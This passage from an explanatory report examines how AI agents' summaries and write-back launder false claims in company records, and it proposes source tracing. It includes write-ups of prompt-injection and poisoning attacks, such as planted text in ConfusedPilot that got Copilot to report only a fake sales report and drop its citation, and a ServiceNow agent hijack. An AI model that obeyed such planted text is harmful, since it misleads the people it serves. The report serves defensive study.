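According to The Hacker News, ServiceNow replied that the system works as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. This reply is partly justified, because an agent working for an administrator needs some of the administrator's powers, and companies can change the settings that made the attack possible. But two of those settings were defaults. ServiceNow grouped agents on the same channel into one team and let them find one another, and AppOmni points out that users often don't realize this.

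AppOmni recommends requiring a person to approve powerful actions and putting agents with different jobs in separate teams. It sells a product that watches for such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and it reports no success rates. A stricter rule would let an agent acting on a ticket do only what both the ticket's author and the person using the agent are allowed to do. That would have protected the restricted ticket, but it would also stop a technician's agent from resetting a password for someone who can't reset it alone.

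### Shared documents and deleted files

Ordinary employees can plant text too. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested Copilot for Microsoft 365, which uses a company's shared files to answer questions. In their scenario, a saleswoman shares a fake report of falling sales, while her manager's genuine report shows that sales are rising.

The fake report alone did not hide the conflicting figures from the director. When the director asked about sales, Copilot presented both sets of figures and linked to both documents. Eve then added that her document "trumps all other documents", and Copilot reported only her version. When she also asked Copilot not to cite the document, giving privacy as the reason, it left out the link. RoyChowdhury and colleagues warn that readers may mistake an answer without a link for Copilot's own knowledge and trust it too much.

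Copilot kept using the fake report for about 42 seconds after Eve deleted the file, or 74 seconds if she deleted only the false text. This happened because Copilot searches an index, a stored copy of the files' contents that it updates at intervals. While Copilot was still using the deleted file, the link in its answer led nowhere, so the director couldn't inspect the source.

A delay of under two minutes on one 2024 system is a small risk by itself. The false figures last much longer if an employee copies them from Copilot's answer into a new document. That document has a trusted colleague as its author and remains after Eve deletes the original, so Copilot can use it to answer the next person's question. Withdrawing a false record therefore means finding such copies as well as the original. RoyChowdhury and colleagues report combining attacks so that one built on another's output, but they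 give no success rate.

### What changes when the stored text is a summary

Most of these cases involve the attacker's own words, not a summary of them.

| Case | What the agent read | Raw text or summary |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Texts planted in an archive | Raw text |
| Park and colleagues | False security write-ups | Raw text |
| Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov | Words added to search results or Reddit threads | Raw text, which the agent then summarized in its report |
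| ForcedLeak | The description field of a web form | Raw text |
| AppOmni | The description field of a ticket | Raw text |
| RoyChowdhury and colleagues | A fake sales report | Raw text, except where Copilot read a document based on its own earlier answer |

None of these cases compares a planted text with a summary of it. There are reasons to expect a summary to be more persuasive in a shared store, but the evidence for them is indirect.

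A summary has an internal author, as the note on Alder's bank details does. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether a named source affects which of two conflicting claims a model accepts. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or product. They first asked which version was right without naming any sources, then attached a source to each table and measured the change:

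preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

P(A) is the probability that the model chooses the first table's answer. In a separate comparison, every model preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had named sources, 11 of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The tests did not include a company's own records, so we can only infer that models would also favor an internal author over a supplier.

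Listing an internal author on a record could also defeat a permission check. In the ServiceNow demonstration, the ticket still belonged to the user who wrote the planted text, so software could in principle compare that user's permissions with the administrator's. If an agent had first summarized the ticket in a new record, that record would list the agent as its author, and the software would check the agent's permissions instead of the user's. This is an inference from how such a check would work, and none of the studies tested it.

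When an agent writes every note in the same format, an outsider's claim looks just like a decision by finance. This may add to readers' trust in the claim, though that is also an inference.

A summary usually leaves out suspicious wording, such as pressure to act quickly or an odd greeting. Dash and colleagues tested their filters on raw texts, so the results don't show how much this helps a planted claim. Summarizing probably also filters out some commands, which might stop some attacks. If an agent had recorded the ServiceNow ticket as "User wants a copy of another ticket", the next agent would have read a description of a request instead of a command. False claims are likely to get through, because an accurate summary repeats them. A command aimed at the summarizer itself can also survive, as in Unit 42's attack on Amazon's service.

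Finally, a summary may match later searches better than the original message. Alder's email might contain greetings, contact details and other business, whereas the note contains little except the words a colleague would search for. Zou and colleagues had to copy the target question into their planted text to make sure the system fetched that text. A summarizer may produce part of this effect without anyone intending it, though none of these studies measured that.

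There is better evidence that some search systems favor text written by AI. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) mixed human-written passages with versions that an AI model, Llama 2, had reworded without changing the meaning. They tested the retrieval model Contriever before and after training it on MS MARCO, a collection widely used to teach such models which passages answer a search. On scientific passages, before the MS MARCO training, Contriever ranked the relevant human passage first in 27.7% of searches and the relevant AI version first in 22.7%. After the training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

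The same reversal occurred on a set of Wikipedia questions, and every retriever tested after training on MS MARCO leaned toward the AI text. Training on smaller, specialized collections had mixed effects. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) offers an explanation. In the training data, passages marked as relevant also tend to differ from the others in fluency and word choice, and AI text differs from human text in similar ways. The retriever can learn to use these features as a shortcut for judging relevance.

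These experiments used reworded passages and public test collections rather than summaries and company records. If the preference carries over, a search of a store that holds both Alder's email and the agent's note would tend to return the note, which omits "Alder says", before the email.

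## What happens when AI-written records are used to write new ones

If a search returns the mail agent's note before Alder's email, the note also affects what the company writes next. Suppose a manager asks which suppliers have approved new bank details. An agent finds Alder's wiki page, includes Alder in its answer and saves the answer as a new wiki page. The new page cites the old page, which cites the CRM note, and nobody has added any evidence from finance.

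### A wiki that a model maintains

Karpathy's LLM Wiki is designed to build new records from AI-written ones. A model writes wiki pages from raw sources, answers questions from those pages rather than the sources, and files good answers as new pages. It follows a file of rules for organizing pages, adding sources and answering questions.

The case for the design is that knowledge accumulates. An ordinary RAG system has to piece together the same five documents every time a question depends on all of them, whereas the wiki keeps the result. Karpathy also argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit, and that a model doesn't get bored or forget to update a cross-reference. The raw sources stay available.

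The main objection is that a wrong summary becomes a source. One commenter on Karpathy's page asks how to stop hallucinations from slowly becoming the "ground truth" as the model rewrites its pages, and suggests tying each claim to an exact quotation from the raw files. Karpathy adds sources one at a time and reads the resulting summaries, which offers some protection, but the design also lets users add many at once with less supervision.

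Karpathy recommends a regular health check in which the model looks for contradictions between pages, outdated claims and missing links, but he doesn't list comparing the pages with the raw sources. Another commenter describes a stricter version that compares each new claim with the pages it affects and, if it finds a serious contradiction, stops the import until a person resolves it. This would catch a page that disagrees with related pages, but not an error that the model had already copied to all of them.

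### What the wiki studies measured

Wen and Ku (2026), in *Knowledge Compounding*, tested a version of Karpathy's design on four related questions about a piece of software and its developer, mainly measuring token use. The wiki used about 47,000 tokens, compared with an estimated 13,600 for ordinary RAG and 305,000 for giving the model the whole source document each time. Wen and Ku projected that the wiki would still use more tokens than RAG after 30 days, but they argue that the extra tokens are an investment because the wiki gained a page and five facts it could reuse.

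The wiki lacked the answer to the third question, so the system searched the web and added what it found to the developer's page. It then answered the fourth question from that page, using about 4,000 tokens and no further search. Wen and Ku didn't test what would have happened if the web page had been wrong. They point out that saved pages can outlast the model that wrote them, which would also be true of a wrong page.

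One of the system's rules could make such an error harder to correct. If the system's memory indicates that the wiki covers a topic, the system must consult the wiki first and may search the web only if the wiki lacks the answer. The rule saves money, but a wrong page counts as an answer, so the system skips the search that might have exposed the mistake. The model itself also chooses which answers to save. In the example Wen and Ku quote, it rated a new page's importance without addressing whether the page was correct.

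In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a larger system, a wiki, on questions that require facts from several documents. On three public test sets, it scored 2.0 to 8.1 points higher than the best competing system on F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. It did slightly worse than one competitor on questions about a single document (76.0% against 78.3%), which Ming and colleagues attribute to summaries that sometimes omit fine details. Caveats could be lost in the same way.

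Their system includes an Error Book, a running list of mistakes the model makes when writing pages. Software looks for faults such as broken links, and a model compares pages with their sources and with one another. The system turns each recurring mistake into a rule for writing later pages and repairs the pages that contain it. Without the Error Book, scores fell by 3.4 to 4.0 points. It's unclear how much of that benefit came from checking facts, because broken links made up 29–64% of the errors found, depending on the documents. Ming and colleagues also didn't plant false sources, and a page that accurately summarized one would pass the comparison with its source.

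### How a wrong entry survives

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an AI agent's memory. The agent took notes on long conversations that included pictures, and merged new notes into old ones as it went. The researchers chose questions that the agent could answer correctly, then changed the relevant notes to give a plausible wrong answer. They let the rest of the conversation run and asked the questions again. As a control, they repeated each test with an edit that only changed the order of the sentences.

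Of the 133 distorted facts, 80% were still in the agent's memory at the end. The agent answered wrongly in 45% of cases, compared with 2% in the controls. In 97% of the wrong answers, it quoted a distorted note as evidence, so a reader who checked the answer against the memory would have found a match.

A distortion raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when another note or picture did. A company may have many documents about a product's features but only one note about whether finance approved an account, so an error in the approval note is more dangerous than one in a product document.

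Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time, and the agent didn't save its answers as new notes. The experiment therefore shows that an error can survive and mislead, but it doesn't show whether errors build up.

Some evidence that errors build up comes from agents that save lessons about how to do tasks. *When Should Agents Remember* (2026) found that such lessons often helped with similar tasks but damaged performance on others, and that errors accumulated as the agent saved more lessons. *Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent that keeps adding experience without consolidating it can do worse than one with no memory.

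Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared two agents that wrote themselves advice from records of past tasks. One saved the advice, while the other discarded it after each task and kept only the records. The agent that discarded its advice succeeded more often in all four comparisons. With the model Llama-4-Scout, it completed 55% of simulated household tasks, compared with 27% for the agent that saved its advice. The difference was much smaller with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks (96% compared with 93%).

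A bad lesson may come back after someone deletes it. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle they call error reproduction, in which an agent acts on a wrong rule and records what it did, and a later summary of that record produces the same rule again. They found links between earlier and later lessons that fit this explanation, but those links don't prove that one caused the other. In the Alder case, someone might delete the false note after the company has paid an invoice to the new account. An agent that later summarized the accurate payment history could reasonably conclude that the account was approved, even though the company made the payment only because of the false note.

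### A simple model of the error share

A small calculation shows when such errors would stay rare and when they would spread. Suppose the model rewrites the whole wiki in rounds, and each new page draws on one page from the previous round. Let r be the probability that a new page is wrong when it draws on a sound page, and q the probability that it is wrong when it draws on a wrong one. If w is the share of wrong pages now, the share in the next round is

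w′ = r(1 − w) + qw

The share stops changing when w′ = w, which gives

w = r / (1 − q + r)

The table assumes that r is 2% and that the wiki starts with no errors.

| Round | Wrong pages if q = 0.5 | Wrong pages if q = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 4% | 9% |
| 10 | 4% | 16% |
| 20 | 4% | 26% |
| Long run | 4% | 40% |

The model makes new mistakes at the same rate in both columns, but it corrects old ones at different rates. When q is 0.5, half of the wrong pages lead to a sound page in the next round, so errors disappear almost as fast as they arise. When q is 0.97, only 3% of the wrong pages lead to a sound one.

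The experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests rough, realistic values for r and q, although it measured answers instead of pages. With r at 2% and q at 45%, the long-run share is about 3.5%. If nothing else in memory supports the right answer, q rises to about 70% and the share to about 6%. The 97% in their results is the share of wrong answers that quoted a distorted note, so it isn't an estimate of q. q could plausibly be close to 1 when an agent copies a statement it can't check, as the wiki agent did with "Finance approved new bank details". The planted lines that survived five rounds of compaction in Dabirsiaghi's test also suggest a high q.

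The 40% figure depends heavily on assuming that each round replaces the last. If old pages stay in use and each new page draws on a randomly chosen existing page, the long-run share of wrong pages is the same, but the wiki approaches it far more slowly. With q at 0.97, a wiki that began with only sound pages and grew to ten times its size would have about 4% wrong pages. Karpathy's design falls between these two cases, because the model revises existing pages as well as adding new ones.

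The calculation also treats every page as either right or wrong and assumes that r and q never change. Real pages usually draw on several others, which could reduce errors if a correct page exposes a wrong one, or increase them if one wrong source is enough to make the new page wrong. Nobody appears to have measured r and q for a company wiki.

### What checking against raw sources changes

Now suppose that someone compares every new page with the raw sources before saving it, and finds and fixes a share c of the wrong ones. The long-run share becomes

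w = (1 − c)r / (1 − (1 − c)(q − r))

With q at 0.97, a check that catches half of the wrong pages cuts their long-run share from 40% to about 2%. A check that catches only a fifth cuts it to about 7%. A weak check helps so much because every round gives it another chance to catch an error copied from earlier pages.

However, the check has to use the original material. *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) tested a system that saves an answer only if the documents it retrieved support it, its citations refer to those documents, and it isn't a near copy of something already in the store. Those documents can include answers the system saved earlier, so an answer based on a wrong saved answer could pass.

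| System | Questions for which the store had a relevant document | Citation score (F1) | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 20% | 58% | 0 |
| Saves every answer | 70% | 17% | 500 |
| Saves answers that pass the checks | 41% | 33% | 140 |

Saving every answer made the store look far more useful but made its citations much worse. The checks recovered part of the loss. The first column may overstate the benefit of write-back, since a saved answer to one question will resemble the next question on the same subject, whether or not the answer is correct. Chinthala used a small model with 3 billion parameters and didn't test long-term effects.

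Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they had an agent look for errors in its own memory. When nobody told it that its answer was wrong, it missed about two-thirds of the distorted facts because the notes matched the answer. The repair procedure returned to the original conversation only if the agent had already decided that a note was faulty. Returning to it could help substantially. On questions about conflicting information, repairs raised a small model's accuracy from 46% to 73%, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to restoring details lost when the agent first took notes. The procedure also made 3.5% of the previously correct answers wrong, an effect that the formula above does not include.

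Even a perfect comparison with the raw sources would only restore "Alder says" to the note. Someone would still have to check finance's own records to find out whether the clerk was right. This kind of check is easy for some subjects. A third commenter on Karpathy's page keeps about 7,500 notes on a group of servers, and scripts regularly update the notes from the servers themselves, so a mistake about a server's settings should not last long.

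A company can also keep AI-written pages separate from its other records. *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026) warns that errors in saved text may affect the answers to later questions. Its method stores that text in a separate index so that people can inspect it and remove it if necessary.

### Model collapse

Write-back resembles model collapse, a better-known problem that Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. When developers train a model on text that earlier models generated, its output becomes less varied and eventually stops resembling the original human text. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) explains this with a die. If ten rolls of a fair die happen to include no 2, and someone makes a new die to match those results, the new die will never roll a 2. Each generation of models can lose rare material in the same way.

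Write-back changes only the documents a model reads and leaves the model itself unchanged. A company can quickly correct a wrong page, but removing something from a trained model is much harder. The harm also differs from that of training on generated text, because laundering affects how much readers trust a claim and can occur after a single summary. Keeping the older material helps with both problems. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that models don't collapse if developers add generated text to the original data instead of replacing that data.

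### Simulations of retrieval

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) ran an early large-scale test of write-back in *Spiral of Silence*. They took 200 questions from each of four public test sets, had five language models answer them, and added the answers to the documents that the models searched. After ten rounds of this, human-written text made up less than 10% of the top 50 search results.

The share of correct answers stayed about the same across rounds, but the search results got worse. On one set of questions, the chance of finding the right answer among the top five results fell by an average of 21% between the first round and the last. In each later round, fewer than 1% of questions changed from right to wrong or back. In the terms of the model above, r was low and q was high. When a model answered wrongly in the tenth round, the top results almost never contained the right answer, even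 though human-written documents with that answer were still in the collection.

Those models are now several generations old. Druck and Smith, of the firm Graphite, ran 1,528 simulations with newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each round, a model answered the same question ten times from a set of web pages. It then expanded one or more of the answers into articles, which the researchers either added to the set or used to replace original pages. They counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things or, if the question didn't call for a list, when all ten were paraphrases of one another. This happened by the end of 80% of the simulations.

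Among questions that asked for a list, such as the best video games, 3% had collapsed before the model read any of its own writing. This rose to 23% after one model-written article replaced an original page, and only to 29% after such articles replaced every page. The models cited their own articles more often than the other pages, even when Druck and Smith allowed for differences in quality. In one simulation, the game *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start and in none at the end.

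These results concern how varied the answers are rather than whether they are true. Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer, because those answers should agree. The simulations also added no new human writing, and adding some would probably slow the effect. The danger for a company would be that a minority view or an unusual explanation disappears from its records and the remaining pages then seem to confirm one another.

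Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, describe a process in which AI-written pages first crowd out other sources, and poor or malicious content may then get in among them. When the researchers added malicious pages, an older keyword-matching search method let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers based on language models blocked more of it.

How carefully people check what they reuse may matter more than whether they use AI. Garetto and colleagues modeled mathematically how answers to a new question spread as people copy them back onto the web. When people used AI for a minority of their answers and checked them about as well as they checked search results, slightly fewer bad answers spread than without AI. When they relied mainly on AI and checked much less, about ten times as many bad answers spread. The researchers chose these rates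 themselves and changed several at once, so the result illustrates a risk but doesn't predict its size.

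## Why several records that agree may have one source

A reader who doubts a record often looks for a second one that agrees with it. This check fails if both records come from the same source. In circular reporting, one source appears to be several because later reports copied it, and the first publisher sometimes cites a copy as proof.

Suppose a manager reads Alder's wiki page aloud at a meeting, and a note-taking agent writes in the summary, "Finance has signed off on Alder's account change." The company has told its payment agent to confirm any change of bank in a second record. The agent finds three records by different authors in different systems, all based on the clerk's email. Write-back can easily add more records based on that same email.

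### How much a copy adds

Bayes' rule gives the value of each extra record. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A new report multiplies the odds by the ratio

L = P(report | claim true) ÷ P(report | claim false)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that finance approved the account, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report of approval is four times as likely if finance approved the account as if it didn't. One report raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. Three independent reports raise them to 64 to 9, or 88%.

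Reports are independent in this sense if, once we know whether finance approved, seeing one report doesn't change how likely we are to see another. Reports from two employees who each asked a different person in finance would be nearly independent. The wiki page and the CRM note are not, because the wiki agent copies the note whether or not finance approved anything. Given the note, the page is equally likely either way, so L is 1 and the odds don't change.

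| Records the payment agent has found | Probability of approval if each record had its own source | Probability if all descend from Alder's email |
|---|---|---|
| CRM note | 31% | 31% |
| CRM note and wiki page | 64% | 31% |
| CRM note, wiki page and meeting summary | 88% | 31% |

Readers seldom know for certain whether a record is a copy. Suppose an independent second record would report approval 80% of the time if finance had approved and 20% of the time if it hadn't, while a copy always does. If d is the probability that the second record is a copy, then

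L = (d + 0.8(1 − d)) ÷ (d + 0.2(1 − d))

When d is 0.5, L is only 1.5, and the second record raises the probability from 31% to 40% instead of to 64%. An even chance of copying therefore removes almost three-quarters of the gain.

Copies have some value because, if they agree, the claim probably didn't change as it was copied. A copier who checks the claim first also adds evidence that it is true. If the wiki agent copied approvals only after finding them in finance's log, its page would be less likely to exist when finance had refused, so L would be greater than 1.

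### An invented nickname on Wikipedia

In July 2008, an American student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to add a nickname he had made up, "Brazilian aardvark". British newspapers, including the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, later used the name, and so did a book from a university press. Wikipedia's article then cited a 2010 story in the *Telegraph* as evidence for the nickname.

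The newspapers didn't say where they had found the name, so the *Telegraph* looked like a separate source. *The New Yorker* made the story public in 2014. The dates supported Breves, because Wikipedia keeps a dated copy of every version of an article and a web search found no use of the name before the edit. By 2014 the claim had become partly true, since some people did use the nickname, but repeating a claim that something was approved can't make it true.

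Wikipedia's sourcing policy forbids editors from citing Wikipedia itself, websites that copy it, or publications that took the material from it. Editors may use an article's references, but they should read them and cite them directly. The rule is hardest to apply when a newspaper doesn't admit to using Wikipedia, because an editor then has to suspect it and compare dates.

### Curveball and the intelligence on Iraq

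In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, largely because they believed the country was making them in mobile factories. Investigators found no such factories after the 2003 invasion. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry, traced the belief almost entirely to one Iraqi, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story.

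Curveball never worked directly with the United States. According to the National Security Archive, German intelligence noticed him after he arrived at a refugee center in 1999. A foreign service questioned him, refused to let US officials do so, and passed the results to the US Defense Department. The department issued almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check whether he was truthful. The October 2002 assessment attributed the finding on mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources".

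Three other sources had each supplied only one report. The agencies had judged one of them a fabricator in May 2002, and another took back his story in 2003. Copying therefore explains only part of the case. The reports gave readers the impression of broad support when nearly all of it came from one man.

The format of the reports contributed to this. The WMD Commission found that analysts often couldn't tell from a series of CIA reports whether one source had repeated himself or several sources agreed. The New York Times (2004) quoted Jami Miscik, a CIA official, as saying that an internal review had found single sources described in more than one way, so that a source could seem to corroborate himself. In the president's daily briefings, too, a run of short items on one subject looked like growing evidence even when they all came from the same person. One official's questions could also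 prompt further items.

People who doubted Curveball assumed that the case didn't depend on him. A senior CIA officer testified that a foreign official had warned him in 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. The officer passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed other reports supported the conclusion.

Another CIA officer argued that some of the apparent confirmation showed only that Curveball had been to a certain place, not that he knew of any weapons work there. In spring 2003, US-led forces found two trailers, and a CIA assessment presented them as evidence of the program. Curveball looked at photographs and said that some components resembled those he had described, but he was only confirming his own story. Investigators later concluded that the trailers almost certainly produced hydrogen. A company would also be letting a source confirm its own story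 if it checked Alder's email by phoning the number in its signature.

The investigators exposed Curveball by looking for evidence that didn't come from him. In 2003, they interviewed people he had named as colleagues on the program, and found that they knew nothing about it. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the program began. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when he said he was present at an accident that killed 12 workers. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and he couldn't explain how trailers had passed through a site where satellite images showed a six-foot wall. Analysts had known about the wall in 2001, but guessed it was a temporary structure meant to deceive them.

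Allied governments can produce the same illusion when they exchange findings but keep their sources secret. The commission cites this practice as one reason Western intelligence services seemed to agree about Iraq. It also describes three reports from a foreign service about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, all based on forged documents. UN nuclear inspectors recognized the forgeries as soon as they examined them. One document referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

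The CIA introduced fuller descriptions of its sources in September 2004. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities* reports on a 2007 directive that required structured information about the sources behind every significant judgment. The current rules, in *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), direct analysts to take the description of an intelligence source from the original document and to explain any substantial change, which makes it harder for one source to look like two. The rules also encourage a statement about the sources as a whole, which should assess the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence, according to ODNI's *ICD 203*. Federal News Network reports that a standard signed in December 2024 covers the citation of public and commercial data,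 including AI services.

### Copied notes in hospitals

Doctors often start a patient's daily note by copying an earlier one and updating it. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined about 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier text. About half of the duplicated text was originally written by someone else. The paper suggests that copying is so common because it helps clinicians cope with the record system.

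A copied observation can look like a new one. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) studied notes from an intensive care unit. In 18 of the 173 notes they checked by hand, the entire physical examination section was text from another author. Someone who compared such a note with its source might think that two doctors had examined the patient and agreed. The study doesn't report whether the second doctor also examined the patient, or whether any reader drew this conclusion.

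The copied text contained 521 errors, in 149 of the 173 notes. Most were omissions, such as a treatment plan that didn't mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Others were statements that had been true when first written but were now out of date. For example, one note recorded an improved blood-oxygen reading and a plan to stop the drug dobutamine, although the reading had since fallen and the doctors had restarted the drug. Only these out-of-date statements became more common as the copied share of a note rose, and the link was weak (a correlation of 0.22). The single reviewer didn't check typed text, so the study can't show that copying causes more errors than typing.

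On the page, copied text looks like typed text. A hospital clinician quoted in *Medical and nursing clinician perspectives* complained that the uniform font and color made it hard to scan for entries by particular people. But Epic, the record system in the intensive care study, logs the origin of every character in a note. Grattan and colleagues used an Epic feature to highlight the copied text, then compared it with medication records, scan reports and signed orders.

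Some hospitals have banned copying. Earlier research found that bans reduced readmissions, but Grattan and colleagues say bans haven't proved a lasting way to stop copying. Advice to copy carefully relies on clinicians remembering to update what they copy. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians admitted that they sometimes forgot, especially when busy.

### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

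Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its AI model Grok, in October 2025. According to Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (2026), it began as a copy of Wikipedia to which Grok added material. If an AI assistant finds the same fact in both encyclopedias, the Grokipedia entry may therefore be a copy of the Wikipedia entry rather than independent confirmation.

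AI assistants cite Grokipedia as a source. Tech Digest reports that ChatGPT cited it nine times when *The Guardian* tested the assistant with more than a dozen questions. The citations tended to appear on obscure topics, where an independent source would be hardest to find. Grokipedia still accounts for a small share of AI citations. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an article in the public relations trade publication Everything-PR, gives counts by the analytics firm Ahrefs of 356,200 AI citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia, a ratio of about 1 to 70.

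beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes an analyst who found that ChatGPT often lists Grokipedia among its first sources, while Google's AI Overviews usually show it beside several others. Google's approach seems safer, and it is when the other sources are independent. If one of them is the Wikipedia article that Grokipedia copied, the list shows agreement that doesn't exist.

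Grokipedia also contains material of uneven quality that Wikipedia lacks. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) credits it with finding details in obscure parts of the internet. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes a Cornell Tech analysis that found 34 citations of the conspiracy site InfoWars and 42 of the white nationalist forum Stormfront. A reader who sees only "Grokipedia" in a chatbot's list of sources can't tell which kind of material the claim is based on.

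The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database that includes *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026), a summary of news coverage of the problem. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the organization's official view. An agent could easily save it under "OECD findings" without the label or the warning, and the news stories would then seem to have an international body's support.

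### Which rules would work for agents

Wikipedia's ban would also work well in a company. The company could decide that nothing an agent wrote counts as confirmation, and that the payment agent must use original material. Software can enforce this if it marks the records that agents write, and agents could still use those records to find the originals. The rule isn't sufficient, though, because two emails from Alder's clerk would both be original material but have the same source.

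Software can also compare dates, as *The New Yorker* did. A record that existed before Alder's email arrived can't be a copy of it, but a later one might be. Recognizing the same claim in different words is difficult. Steinkamp and colleagues could count duplicated words because clinicians copied them exactly. The sentences in the meeting summary and the CRM note share only the word "Finance", so the same method would miss the connection.

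The most useful rule to borrow from intelligence work is to keep one description for each source. A company can go further than the CIA and identify each source, since it rarely needs to hide them. If every record derived from Alder's email carried the email's identifier, the payment agent could count sources instead of records and would find only one. This works only if agents pass on the identifier each time they summarize.

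Other safeguards fail because they rely on someone's memory. When the Defense Department declared one of the Iraqi sources a fabricator, it sent a notice but didn't attach it to his report. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognize that the report was his, which wasn't always clear from the text. His claims were back in use two months later. An agent would do worse, because it starts each new session with only what it has stored.

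Rules against careless copying rely on memory too, but a company could avoid some copying. In the intensive care study, recent laboratory results were added to every note automatically. Notes with more automatic text had slightly fewer out-of-date statements, although the correlation (−0.19) was again weak. Similarly, Alder's wiki page could display the approval status directly from finance's system. If finance had approved nothing, the page would show that, whatever the clerk had claimed by email.

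Even an accurate account of the source may not change a reader's mind. CIA analysts knew about several of the doubts over Curveball but kept believing him because his story was detailed and matched their expectations. Hu's monitors likewise approved actions based on claims marked "unverified". A payment system that requires two distinct origins before acting doesn't depend on the reader's judgment in this way.

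### When tracing a claim is worth the cost

Tracing every claim to its source would take more work than most claims justify. For example, nobody needs to investigate the origin of a note about which sandwiches Alder's sales team likes. In intelligence work, tracing also carries a risk, because details that help an analyst judge a source can expose that person.

The objection is right about most claims, but circular reporting distorts the decision about which ones to check. Suppose a check costs c and always reveals the truth, and acting on a false claim would lose an amount S. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the check is worthwhile when

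(1 − p) × S > c

With p at 31% and a check that costs $20 of an employee's time, the company should check any payment above about $29. If it mistakes three copies for three independent reports, it will believe p is 88% and check only payments above about $162. It would then skip worthwhile checks on payments between those amounts, and more copies would raise the limit further. An invoice for thousands of dollars is worth checking at either value of p, but a company that sees three matching records may not think to do the calculation.

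Recording an origin also takes much less work than reconstructing it. Epic automatically logs where each character in a doctor's note came from. The WMD Commission found that intelligence agencies had no electronic record of which sources their finished papers and briefings relied on, so the agencies had difficulty correcting that work once a source proved false. A company can therefore save the origin of every claim automatically and have people investigate only the claims that could cause a serious loss.

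## Recording where each claim came from

For the claim "Finance approved new bank details", a useful record of its origin would contain the source email and its exact words, the speaker (Alder's clerk) and the time. It would also list each later rewrite, with the model and prompt that produced it, and show whether anyone had checked the claim against finance's own records.

The model and prompt belong in the record because the same email can produce different notes. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026), a review of how to extract evidence from medical papers, recommends recording both and keeping the source version separate from the extraction version. If Alder corrects its email, the company needs to find every note based on the old one. It also needs to find every note written with a prompt that turns out to drop attributions, whoever sent the original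 email.

### The W3C PROV model

A general format for such records already exists. *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards consortium W3C, describes origins using three types of thing and the relations between them. An entity is a thing such as an email, a file or a single sentence. An activity, such as writing a summary, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organization or piece of software that bears responsibility, so Alder's clerk counts as an agent too. A derivation links an entity to an earlier one that contributed to it.

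In the standard's notation, with invented times and labels, the record for the sentence on Alder's wiki page could look like this:

```
agent(clerk, [ prov:type='prov:Person', ex:employer="Alder Supplies" ])
agent(mailAgent, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent', ex:model="model A" ])
agent(wikiAgent, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent', ex:model="model B" ])

entity(email, [ ex:text="have been approved by your finance team" ])
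entity(crmNote, [ ex:text="Finance approved new bank details" ])
entity(wikiLine, [ ex:text="Finance approved new bank details",
                   ex:checkedBy="nobody" ])
entity(mailPrompt, [ prov:type='prov:Plan', ex:version="3" ])
entity(wikiPrompt, [ prov:type='prov:Plan', ex:version="7" ])

wasAttributedTo(email, clerk)
wasGeneratedBy(email, -, 2026-11-16T09:05:00)

activity(summarize, 2026-11-16T09:06:00, 2026-11-16T09:06:04)
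used(summarize, email)
wasGeneratedBy(crmNote, summarize)
wasAssociatedWith(summarize, mailAgent, mailPrompt)
wasDerivedFrom(crmNote, email)

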